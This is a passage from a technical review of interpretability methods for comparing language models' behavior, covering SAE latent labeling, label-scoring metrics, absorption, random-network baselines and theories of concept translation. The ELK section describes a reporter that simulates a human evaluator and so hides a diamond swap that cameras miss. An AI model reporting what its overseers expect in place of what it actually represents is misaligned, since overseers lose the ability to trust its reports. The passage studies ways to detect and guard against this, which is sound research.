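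Kempf and colleagues also criticize the toolkit's main score. If $f$ is the share of prompts on which a behavior appears at all, and $acc$ is how often the judge then attributes it to the right model, the judge-verified difference equals

$$f \cdot (2\,acc - 1).$$

A behavior that appears on 10% of prompts and always points to the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt and points to the right model 55% of the time. An analyst worried about safety would care much more about the first kind. The harmful advice in the Qwen test was of this kind, appearing on 3.4% of prompts with 100% accuracy. Reporting frequency and accuracy separately fixes this problem but still doesn't measure recall. In the paper's own words, the framework "cannot assess if true differences go undetected".

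### Adding the models' own probabilities

All of these methods use only the text a model wrote. A language model also assigns a probability to every word it could have written, and *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses these probabilities. It runs two target models over the same existing text and records the probability each model assigns to each word.

A third model, Longformer, supplies a vector of 768 numbers for each word in its context. Adding the two probabilities gives

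$$x_w = [\,e_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2}\,] \in \mathbb{R}^{770}.$$

An SAE with 3,000 latents then learns to rebuild these vectors. The two probabilities are only 2 of the 770 numbers in each vector and would hardly affect the reconstruction error, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale them up until they make up 70% of the vector's magnitude. A latent then tends to activate on words that appear in similar contexts and that one model predicts better than the other. They keep a latent only if, for its typical word, the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than about 2.7.

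They compared Meta's Llama 2 with OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and papers. Models of the same size from the two families had almost identical perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, yet this comparison produced more latents than any other. Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and OLMo at commas and semicolons. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had much worse perplexity than the base model, 13.9 against 9.9, but 17 of the 26 latents that separated the two favored the chat version, many of them for stylistic features of narrative.

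A reader of text alone could not have found these differences, because both models processed identical text. Probabilities also reveal tendencies too rare to show up in a sample. Suppose one model gives a word a probability of 0.1% in a certain context and another gives it 1%. In 1,000 answers from each model, with one such context per answer, the word would appear about once for the first model and about ten times for the second. That difference of 0.9 percentage points is well below the toolkit's cutoff, but the tenfold difference in probability is easily enough for BehaviorBox to keep the latent.

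Differences in how well models predict other people's text may not appear in what the models write themselves, so Tjuatja and Neubig checked. They chose eight strings from the results for the two 13B models and counted them in 500 texts that each model wrote freely. Six differed significantly in frequency, in the expected direction. A seventh, "morrow" in the old spelling "to-morrow", appeared in none of these texts, but in a larger set of 5,000, Llama wrote it 20 times and OLMo never did.

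The method needs word probabilities from both target models, which the maker of a closed model may not provide. Like the other methods, it also depends on a third model's concepts. The probabilities show that two models differ on a word, but Longformer's vectors largely determine which words are grouped together. If Longformer does not represent a distinction, examples of that distinction will be scattered over many latents.

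The labeling step narrows the results further. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, judges whether the words behind each latent form a coherent group, and the researchers discard any latent for which neither it nor they can find a fitting label. This removes noise, but it would also remove a real difference that follows a distinction of the target models' own with no short name in English.

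## When the labels are wrong

Tjuatja and Neubig discard every latent that nobody can label, but this doesn't remove latents whose labels are clear, plausible and wrong. An analyst who sees only a list of labels can't notice these errors.

### How researchers make and score labels

Automatic labeling began with neurons, the individual units inside a model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 look at texts on which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 XL was active and write a phrase for what they had in common. A language model that knew only the phrase then guessed the neuron's activation on each token of a set of texts. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ is the guess, the simulation score is the correlation between them:

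$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they don't help predict the activations.

Labels for neurons scored poorly, averaging 0.147 in one layer, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the work. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports high error rates even for the most confident labels, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the labels implied. OpenAI, which published the method, warned that a label only describes a correlation, so even one with a high score could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, which may include a new model's answers.

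Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers turned to SAEs. They also found cheaper tests. In 2024, EleutherAI, an open-source research group, estimated that its methods could label 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 for about 1,300 dollars, compared with about 200,000 dollars for earlier ones. In its detection test, a language model receives a label and a few whole texts, and picks the texts on which it expects the latent to fire. Here precision $P$ is the share of the picked texts on which the latent does fire, and recall $R$ is the share of the texts on which it fires that the model picks. F1 combines the two:

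$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision falls when the label is too broad, and recall falls when it is too narrow. EleutherAI also used a test called fuzzing, in which the model judges whether individual tokens in each text are marked correctly.

The result depends heavily on which texts are in the test. EleutherAI used 50 texts on which the latent fires, spread over its range of strengths, and 20 random texts on which it doesn't. If a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad, but the test can detect this error only if "stop" appears in one of the random texts. If one text in 500 contains the word, 20 random texts will include it about 4% of the time, so the bad label will usually get a perfect score.

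Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, replace the random texts with sentences that closely resemble those on which the latent fires. They report that this exposes biases in existing labeling methods, whose labels tend to be too broad and omit a latent's additional meanings. They build their own labels from several components, so that one label can cover several meanings, and refine the labels step by step.

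Tests that only ask whether a latent fires can't detect errors about how strongly it fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates this with 80 artificial latents, each given a correct label and another that reversed the order of strong and medium activations, so that both labels picked out the same texts. The paper reports that yes-or-no and fuzzing-style tests scored the correct label higher for at most 22 of the 80 latents, while a scorer called DAME did so for all of them. Such errors are harmless if an analyst only records whether each latent fires, but not if she compares average or maximum strengths.

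### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures to find out what is wrong with a label.

- **Clarity:** A language model writes texts that fit the label. Clarity is high if the latent fires more strongly on them than on random texts.
- **Responsiveness:** A language model rates existing texts for whether they fit the label. Responsiveness is high if the latent fires more strongly on those that fit.
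- **Purity:** This uses the same ratings, but ranks the texts by activation and computes the ranking's average precision. It is low if unrelated texts also activate the latent strongly.
- **Faithfulness:** The researchers change the latent's strength while the model writes, and measure how much more often the concept then appears.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If $a_c$ is the activation on a text with the concept and $a_n$ on a text without it, the score is

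$$|2\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1|,$$

which is 0 if the activations don't separate the two kinds of text at all and 1 if they separate them perfectly.

One latent in their study responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Clarity was low because a language model asked for texts about belts doesn't usually write that idiom. Responsiveness and purity were high because the existing texts that activated the latent contained the word. This combination of scores indicates a label that is close to the right concept but too broad.

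*SAEExplainer* (2026) documents two similar errors on Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their labels. One latent was labeled as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. It responds to the Dart programming language. Another was labeled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. If a new model wrote more Dart code, a report based on the web development label would measure the change correctly but wrongly describe it as a change in the model's advice on websites.

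To see how common such problems are, Puri and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, for dictionaries of two widths. They compared Neuronpedia's labels with new ones they generated using improved prompts.

| Labels | Latents in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
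| New | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| New | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

A clarity of 0.29 means that a text written to fit the label activates the latent more strongly than a random text only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The new labels did better at both widths, so part of the problem was the labels rather than the latents. The comparison somewhat overstates the new labels' advantage, because Puri and colleagues had used the same measures to improve their prompts. The wider dictionary had worse labels in both the old and new sets, and Puri and colleagues suggest that its concepts are finer and harder to put into words. Width is therefore a trade-off, because a wider dictionary is more likely to contain the latent an analyst needs but less likely to have a good label for it.

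Which model wrote the labels mattered more than how many examples it saw. Clarity rose from 0.39 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.61 with GPT-4o, but only from 0.56 to 0.60 when the number of examples rose from 5 to 50. Among neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity.

The choice of examples can also make a label too narrow. EleutherAI found that labels based on the texts that activate a latent most strongly were narrower than labels based on texts from its whole activation range, and fitted the weaker activations badly. This is a serious problem for the present-or-absent marks in the reading procedure, where a weak activation counts as much as a strong one. Jiang and colleagues avoid it by using random examples on which the latent fires.

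A label can also name a behavior when the latent only responds to the wording that typically accompanies it. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines latents that fire more on reasoning than on other text. The researchers inserted individual tokens into texts and had a language model look for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that dictionaries can favor simple cues that occur alongside reasoning, and reports that steering with the latents hardly changed benchmark results. If a new model wrote phrases like "let me check" more often without checking anything, a latent that responds to those phrases would make the model appear to reason more.

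### Latents that leave cases to other latents

Some labels fit every text on which a latent fires, but also fit many texts on which it doesn't. One cause is absorption, as in the earlier example of dogs and animals. *A is for Absorption* describes a case in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires on variants of that word instead.

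The researchers first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's full activations, to recognize tokens starting with S. This gave them a direction for the property. Latent 1085 is only about a fifth as closely aligned with that direction as latent 6510, but on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 typically does, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Switching off latent 1085 sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but this effect disappeared when they removed the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe's direction and repeated the test. The model therefore still represents that "short" starts with S, but the latent with that label doesn't show it.

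Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more frequent in wider and sparser dictionaries. In their toy model, a broad concept is present in 25% of cases, and a narrower one accompanies it in 5% of all cases. The latent for the broad concept doesn't activate when the narrower one is present, so it misses a fifth of the cases it should detect. These misses are easy to overlook in a detection test, because the test includes only a few of the texts on which the latent doesn't activate. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the problem by having the dictionary learn hierarchies of concepts.

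Dictionaries also split concepts between latents, often harmlessly. *A is for Absorption* gives the example of one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". To detect splits, the researchers train classifiers on one latent, then two, and so on. If adding a latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of the same concept. *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) treats splitting as direct evidence of a hierarchy in the model and uses it to arrange latents into trees.

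That interpretation works for capital letters, but not for splits without a clear boundary. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a latent that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own latent. Each latent's label was accurate when read alone, and the problem became visible only when an expert compared the two. This may be another case of absorption, but confirming it would require a test like the one on "short".

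Splitting a behavior between two latents can hide a difference between models, even when the split is sensible. If the behavior becomes 5 percentage points more common and each latent detects a different half of the cases, each latent's share rises by only 2.5 points. Both increases are below the 3-point cutoff in Jiang and colleagues' toolkit.

### How many labels fail

Kim and colleagues built their system, DECODE, to find out which labels fail and whether the dictionary or the label writer caused the failure. They applied it to 16,384 latents from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Each latent had 20 example texts, labels from three language models, and three automatic scores for each label. Three experts spent about two hours each judging a sample, and a classifier extended their judgments to the remaining latents.

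| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fit | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Latent follows no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Labels miss a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels miss a topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Arbitrary split between two latents | 57 | 18 | 42 |

Only about half of the latents had labels that fit. Most of the others followed no pattern that the experts could recognize, so new labels would not help. This suggests a larger problem with the dictionary than the results of Puri and colleagues do. Both results can be right, because a better prompt can improve labels only for latents that have a pattern.

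The exact counts are unreliable. One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, carefully judged 233 latents as a reference. Averaged over the five verdicts, the experts' judgments reached an F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 against this reference, while the classifier's reached 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contains many hard cases, which probably makes the classifier look worse than it is. The three experts agree on the main cause of failure, but their counts of missed wording range from 70 to 1,187. The number of arbitrary splits may be too low because, by default, the system showed only pairs of latents with fairly similar directions.

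Among latents with no pattern, a version of the system that relied on automatic scores alone identified only 10% as having none and accepted the labels of 58% as correct. An analyst who keeps only latents with good scores would therefore keep many with no clear meaning.

### Plausible labels from random networks

If good labels show that a dictionary has found concepts the model learned, a dictionary trained on a model that has learned nothing should get bad labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted dictionaries to the trained models and to copies with random weights, then labeled and scored 100 latents from each dictionary.

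For the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that a token no longer had a consistent representation. Scores in this control were close to chance, so the test can detect complete noise.

This is probably because a random network still receives a distinct vector for each token and passes much of that information on. A latent can then fire on a single word, and a label naming that word is correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the random models, most activity was concentrated on one or a few tokens in every layer, whereas in the trained models it became more spread out in later layers. Labels for the random and trained models scored similarly, but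 the random models' latents were simpler.

This matters more for explaining the reader than for describing text. A latent that fires on "dog" shows that the target wrote "dog", whatever the reader has learned. But a dictionary full of such latents only counts words, using more compute than that task needs, and its label scores can be as high as those of a dictionary with latents for sarcasm or evasion. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that random baselines are also competitive with a fully trained SAE on four standard measures.

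*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It shows the same kind of error in a randomly initialized language model, where a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences with better than trivial accuracy. It recommends that researchers treat explanations of models as statistical inferences, report their uncertainty, and compare them with results from randomized networks.

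The paper calls the comparison with random networks a low bar because several incompatible explanations may fit the same data equally well. Labels have the same problem. "The word stop" and "stop after don't or won't" can both fit the same 20 examples, and telling which is right requires a text that fits one label but not the other.

### Labeling a latent by its effects

Some latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them alone. EleutherAI describes one in a Pythia model that fired on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. Its effect was much clearer, since it made the model more likely to predict words like "her" and "she" next. Experts using DECODE might well have classified this latent as following no pattern, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that latents defined by their output may need their own category. In *Automatically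 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) score labels by what happens when they intervene on the latent, and report that this method explains latents that other methods miss.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, go further and need no example texts at all. They describe each latent by the direction $e_i$ that its encoder reads and the direction $d_i$ that its decoder writes, and compare both with the model's own token vectors:

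$$\ell_E = e_i W_E^{\top}, \qquad \ell_U = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\,W_U.$$

Here $W_E$ holds the vectors that represent input tokens, $W_U$ turns an internal vector into a score for every possible next token, and Norm is the rescaling the model applies before that step. Tokens with the highest values in $\ell_E$ tend to activate the latent, and those with the highest values in $\ell_U$ are the ones the latent makes more likely.

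By their criteria, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 promote a coherent group of tokens. To check this, they switched off such latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with a latent of similar size without one. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, switching off the coherent latent changed the top token's score more. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents. This is good evidence that the labels describe real effects, but only for latents whose effects show up as related words.

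In Puri and colleagues' comparison, labels based only on a latent's effects, meaning the tokens it promotes, had the best faithfulness, at 0.29 against 0.21 for the team's own labels, but they were less clear, at 0.38 against 0.57. A description of the target's text depends mostly on what makes a latent fire. The latent's effect on the next word reflects what the reader is about to predict, which the target may never write. Using both kinds of evidence seems best, because the effect can explain a latent whose activating texts look unrelated.

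Other researchers defend labels made from text but want to test them more. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an AI agent propose competing labels and try to refute them with targeted prompts. They report that this produces better labels than a single attempt. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) sorts latents by whether their activations relate to agency, events or the story world, and finds that a classifier can recover these categories better than chance from Neuronpedia's existing labels alone. This is stronger support for using many labels together to find broad themes than for trusting any one of them.

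### A label that becomes less reliable with a new target

A label can pass every test on one model's answers and become unreliable on another's, even though neither the label nor the latent has changed. Suppose a latent fires on 80% of the texts that contain its concept and on 2% of the texts that don't. If the concept occurs in a share $p$ of the texts, the share of firings that are correct is

$$\frac{0.8p}{0.8p + 0.02(1-p)}.$$

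Suppose an old model uses the concept in 200 of 1,000 answers. The latent fires on 160 of those 200 and on 16 of the other 800, so about 91% of its firings are correct. A new model uses the concept in only 10 of 1,000 answers. The latent fires on 8 of those 10 and on about 20 of the other 990, so only about 29% of its firings are correct.

| Share of texts with the concept | Correct firings, as a share of all firings | F1 |
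|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test | 98% | 0.88 |
| 20%, old model | 91% | 0.85 |
| 1%, new model | 29% | 0.42 |

The comparison between the two models still points in the right direction, since the latent fires on 17.6% of the old model's answers and 2.8% of the new model's. But an analyst who reads some of the new model's marked answers will find that most don't fit the label, and may wrongly conclude that it was always bad. She would also overestimate the concept's frequency in the new model almost threefold. If she knows both error rates, she can correct a measured share $m$ with

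$$p = \frac{m - 0.02}{0.8 - 0.02}.$$

The correction fails if the error rates change. Suppose the concept occurs in 1% of both models' answers, but the new model writes more texts that resemble it, and the latent fires on 6% of the answers without the concept instead of 2%. The share of all answers on which the latent fires then rises from 2.8% to 6.7%. This increase would exceed the toolkit's 3-point cutoff and appear as a change in the concept, even though the concept's frequency has stayed the same. A label is therefore worth checking on a sample of each target model's answers, including answers on which the latent does not fire.

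### Telling a bad label from a missing concept

Suppose the analyst suspects that a new model replaces hard questions with easier ones, as in the first worked example, but no label in the description mentions this. To find out why, she can collect answers that she knows make this substitution and others that don't, matched for topic and length. She then trains classifiers on some of these answers, without using the description's labels, and tests them on the rest.

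| Result on the remaining answers | Likely problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One latent separates the two sets, but its label describes something else | Bad label | Write a new label |
| A few latents separate them only when combined | Split or absorbed concept | Count those latents together |
| The full activations separate them, but the latents do not | Concept missing from the dictionary | Use a different dictionary, or the classifier itself |
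| Even the full activations do not separate them | Concept apparently missing from the reader | Try another layer or another reader |

A classifier trained on the full activations will often do somewhat better than any single latent, so a small gap doesn't prove that a latent is missing. In the first-letter tests of *A is for Absorption*, no dictionary's latents matched the linear probes. A successful classifier doesn't prove much about the reader, since classifiers can find signals even in random networks. If a copy of the reader with random weights does equally well, the classifier is probably relying on individual words.

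A failed classifier is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the reader may represent the behavior at another layer or in a form that a simple classifier can't use. But if classification still fails with larger samples, other layers and more flexible classifiers, new labels or a wider dictionary won't help, and the analyst needs a reader that has learned the distinction.

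## Theoretical reasons for concepts to match or differ

An analyst who needs a reader that makes a particular distinction wants to know how likely another model is to have learned it. Two models trained on similar text may develop similar concepts, because the same distinctions help both predict the text. But training doesn't require this, and their concepts can come to differ in several ways.

### Three forms of mismatch

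The reader may lack a concept altogether, as in the earlier example of a reader that can't tell chess blunders from sound moves.

The two models may also divide the same cases differently. Suppose the target refuses some requests because it can't help and others because its rules forbid them, while the reader has latents for medical, legal and financial refusals. If the rules become stricter, the description shows more refusals of all three kinds but not their shared cause. This may have happened with the altered Qwen model, whose much shorter answers the toolkit's dictionary missed.

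One label may also cover different cases in each model. If jokes about politicians counted as harmful in the target's training but not in the reader's, the statement "the new model writes less harmful content" can be true under one model's meaning of "harmful" and false under the other's. This kind of mismatch is probably the worst for an analyst, because she gets a confident statement that she has no reason to question.

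Conditional entropy gives a common measure for all three. If $T$ is the target's concept and $R$ stands for all of the reader's concepts, then

$$H(T \mid R) = -\sum_{t,r} P(t,r)\log_2 P(t \mid r)$$

is the uncertainty about $T$, in bits, that remains once $R$ is known. It is zero when $T$ is a function of $R$, so that a perfect translation exists. In the example of the refusals, suppose the two reasons are equally common within every topic. The topic then reveals nothing about the reason, and $H(T \mid R)$ is 1 bit. If all medical refusals come from the rules and all others from inability, it is zero, but only until a new target breaks the pattern.

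### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine described an extreme version of the problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and checks by asking "Gavagai?" about other rabbits and an owl. The speaker agrees about each rabbit and disagrees about the owl.

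All of these answers fit "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts. She could point to the ear, then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine replied that the words she takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply works.

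*Concept Alignment* (2024) applies the argument to people and chatbots, and concludes that mutual understanding depends on shared conceptual structure rather than on using language together. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares Quine's linguist to engineers who try to work out what a machine's terms refer to. A reader that has only the target's text is in a similar position to the linguist.

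An analyst with access to the target's activations has more evidence, because she can check which internal directions are active on a picture of a rabbit's ear or a sentence about one, and change them to see what happens. Quine allowed only observable behavior as evidence because he thought nothing else could bear on meaning. Someone who thinks internal structure also bears on meaning can agree that text is not enough and still expect activations to settle some questions. Quine himself went further and held that there is no fact about which translation is right, and that this indeterminacy "withstands even … the whole truth about nature". The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, and nobody concludes from this that the sciences have no facts to describe.

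Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a network with two hidden layers of three units each, which computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Even for this tiny network, several incompatible algorithms passed strict causal tests, and each could be located in several places. In large models, it is hard to tell whether a mechanism that researchers have found is the only one behind a behavior (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

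Quine's alternatives are harmless for the reading procedure, though. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" apply to the same texts, so switching between them doesn't change any count. Alternative labels are harmful when they apply to different new texts, as the two earlier labels for the "stop" latent do. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) shows that learners can handle infinitely many candidate meanings if they rank them by plausibility. That helps with labels only if the label writer finds the concept behind the latent plausible.

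### Ontology identification

The same difficulty appears when developers train a system to report information represented inside another system. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake, the video still looks fine, but the predictor's computations must reflect the swap to predict the video correctly. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from those computations.

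People can train a reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters do equally well on these. Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state and $v$ the video it predicts. One reporter, the direct translator, computes an answer $f(z)$ by converting the predictor's variables into human concepts. The other, the human simulator, computes $h(v)$, the answer a person would give after seeing the video and the actions. In every training case, $f(z) = h(v)$. If a thief later makes a swap that no person could detect, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the direct translator, and if people mislabeled some cases, the human simulator fits the labels better.

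Christiano and colleagues use the term ontology identification for the special case where the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds to the human one in some way, and the task is to find the correspondence. This can be easy, for example if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, because a translator can then search the points for the diamond. But the predictor might instead use concepts with no simple relation to objects. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where people wouldn't recognize the predictor's concepts as abstractions.

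Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and look for a way each could fail. AI assistants could teach people more about the vault so that they can label more cases, but the predictor may still contain information that people can't feasibly learn. People could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might not include diamonds. A penalty on complicated reporters could favor the direct translator, since the human simulator has to include a model of human reasoning. However, the complexity of that model is fixed, while the complexity of translation can grow with the size of the predictor. These are worst cases, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

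The same argument applies to an explainer model, which puts the target's activations into words. The explainer takes the place of the reporter, the target that of the predictor, and the reader that of the person. If developers train the explainer only on examples that the reader already describes correctly, it could get a perfect score by saying what the reader would say about the text, without learning to translate the target's activations. To expose this, the developers would need examples outside the reader's vocabulary and another source of correct answers, such as behaviors they had planted themselves.

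*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the result. In one case, the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. A training method that depends only on behavior, and does not favor any of the equally capable systems, may then produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system simulates the evaluator. The proof assumes that the system and its developers use the same set of variables, so a reporter can fail in this way even without ontology mismatch. With a mismatch, it may also be unclear what an honest answer would be. The theorem does not rule out methods that also use the system's internals.

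De Blanc (2011) tries to construct a translation directly in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He considers an agent with a goal defined in terms of its old model of the world, such as keeping the atoms in a room at a certain temperature. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal may no longer be defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His solution is a map $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, so that the agent can apply its old goal to the translated states. He chooses $\phi$, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model predicts the other's behavior as accurately as possible.

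In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that a corridor has four locations and then learns that it has five. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. In the best of ten runs, the procedure matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle location about equally between the two old inner ones. A goal of standing at the right end therefore carries over to the new model. The middle location does not translate well. After mapping it to the old model and back, only about 28% of the probability returns to the middle. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large ontologies.

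### When a translation must exist

The ends of the corridor translate well because both models tie them to the same observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) develops a more general condition for translation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain the connection between the observations with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell call any hidden variable a latent, not just an entry in a dictionary. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

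$$\text{Mediation:}\quad P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

$$\text{Redundancy:}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

Mediation means that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions for two distant parts of its container. Measuring either part gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one part provide almost no information about the other.

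The theorem states that if Alice's variable $\Lambda^A$ is a natural latent and Bob's variable $\Lambda^B$ satisfies mediation, then $H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) = 0$. Alice's concept is then a function of Bob's, whatever else his model contains. In the exact case, redundancy means that Alice can compute $\Lambda^A$ from $X_1$ or from $X_2$ and get the same value. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda^B$, so the two computed values are too. Two independent values that are always equal must be constant, so $\Lambda^A$ is constant given $\Lambda^B$, which means $\Lambda^B$ determines it.

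Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his hidden variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must satisfy redundancy to be a function of Bob's in both cases.

Real concepts rarely meet such conditions exactly. Let $\epsilon_{med}$ be the error in Bob's mediation condition, measured in bits as the divergence between the true distribution and the one the condition requires. Let $\epsilon_{red}$ be the most uncertainty about $\Lambda^A$ that can remain after seeing just one of the observations. Then

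$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the bias is close to one half, so $\epsilon_{red}$ is only about 0.058 bits. The flips are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{med}$ is zero. By the bound, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 of the roughly 1 bit of uncertainty about the majority result. Small errors therefore have only a limited effect here, although the bound worsens as the number of separate observations grows.

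To apply this to a reader, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the two halves of a long answer. The answer's language can be identified from either half, so a reader whose concepts fully explain the connection between the halves must distinguish the languages, even if it represents them in an unfamiliar way. But the first half may contain no evidence of a single wrong number in the second. The theorem therefore gives more reason to expect a shared concept for behaviors that run through a whole answer than for isolated ones.

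An analyst can rely on this result only as far as its assumptions hold. A reader much weaker than its target will predict text less well, so the two models will assign different probabilities. A dictionary reconstructs only part of the reader's activations, so its latents may fail to satisfy mediation even if the full model does. Natural latents also do not always exist. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that models converge in practice, including the Platonic representation hypothesis, which the next section examines, but they say agents would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

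### Information that a reader can use

A translation can exist and still be too hard to compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set $V$ of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. Let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that method $f$ gives to outcome $y$ after seeing $x$. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is

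$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right],$$

which is the average penalty of the best available method. Usable information is the reduction in this penalty compared with seeing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

If $V$ contains every possible method, usable information equals the ordinary measure of shared information, but for a limited observer it can be much lower. Suppose a message says either "attack" or "wait", with equal probability, and the sender protects it with strong public-key encryption. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it and gain 1 bit. A realistic observer without the key can do no better than give each message a probability of one half. Its penalty is 1 bit with or without the encrypted text, so its usable information is zero. If a weaker cipher let it identify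 the message 90% of the time, it would gain about 0.53 bits.

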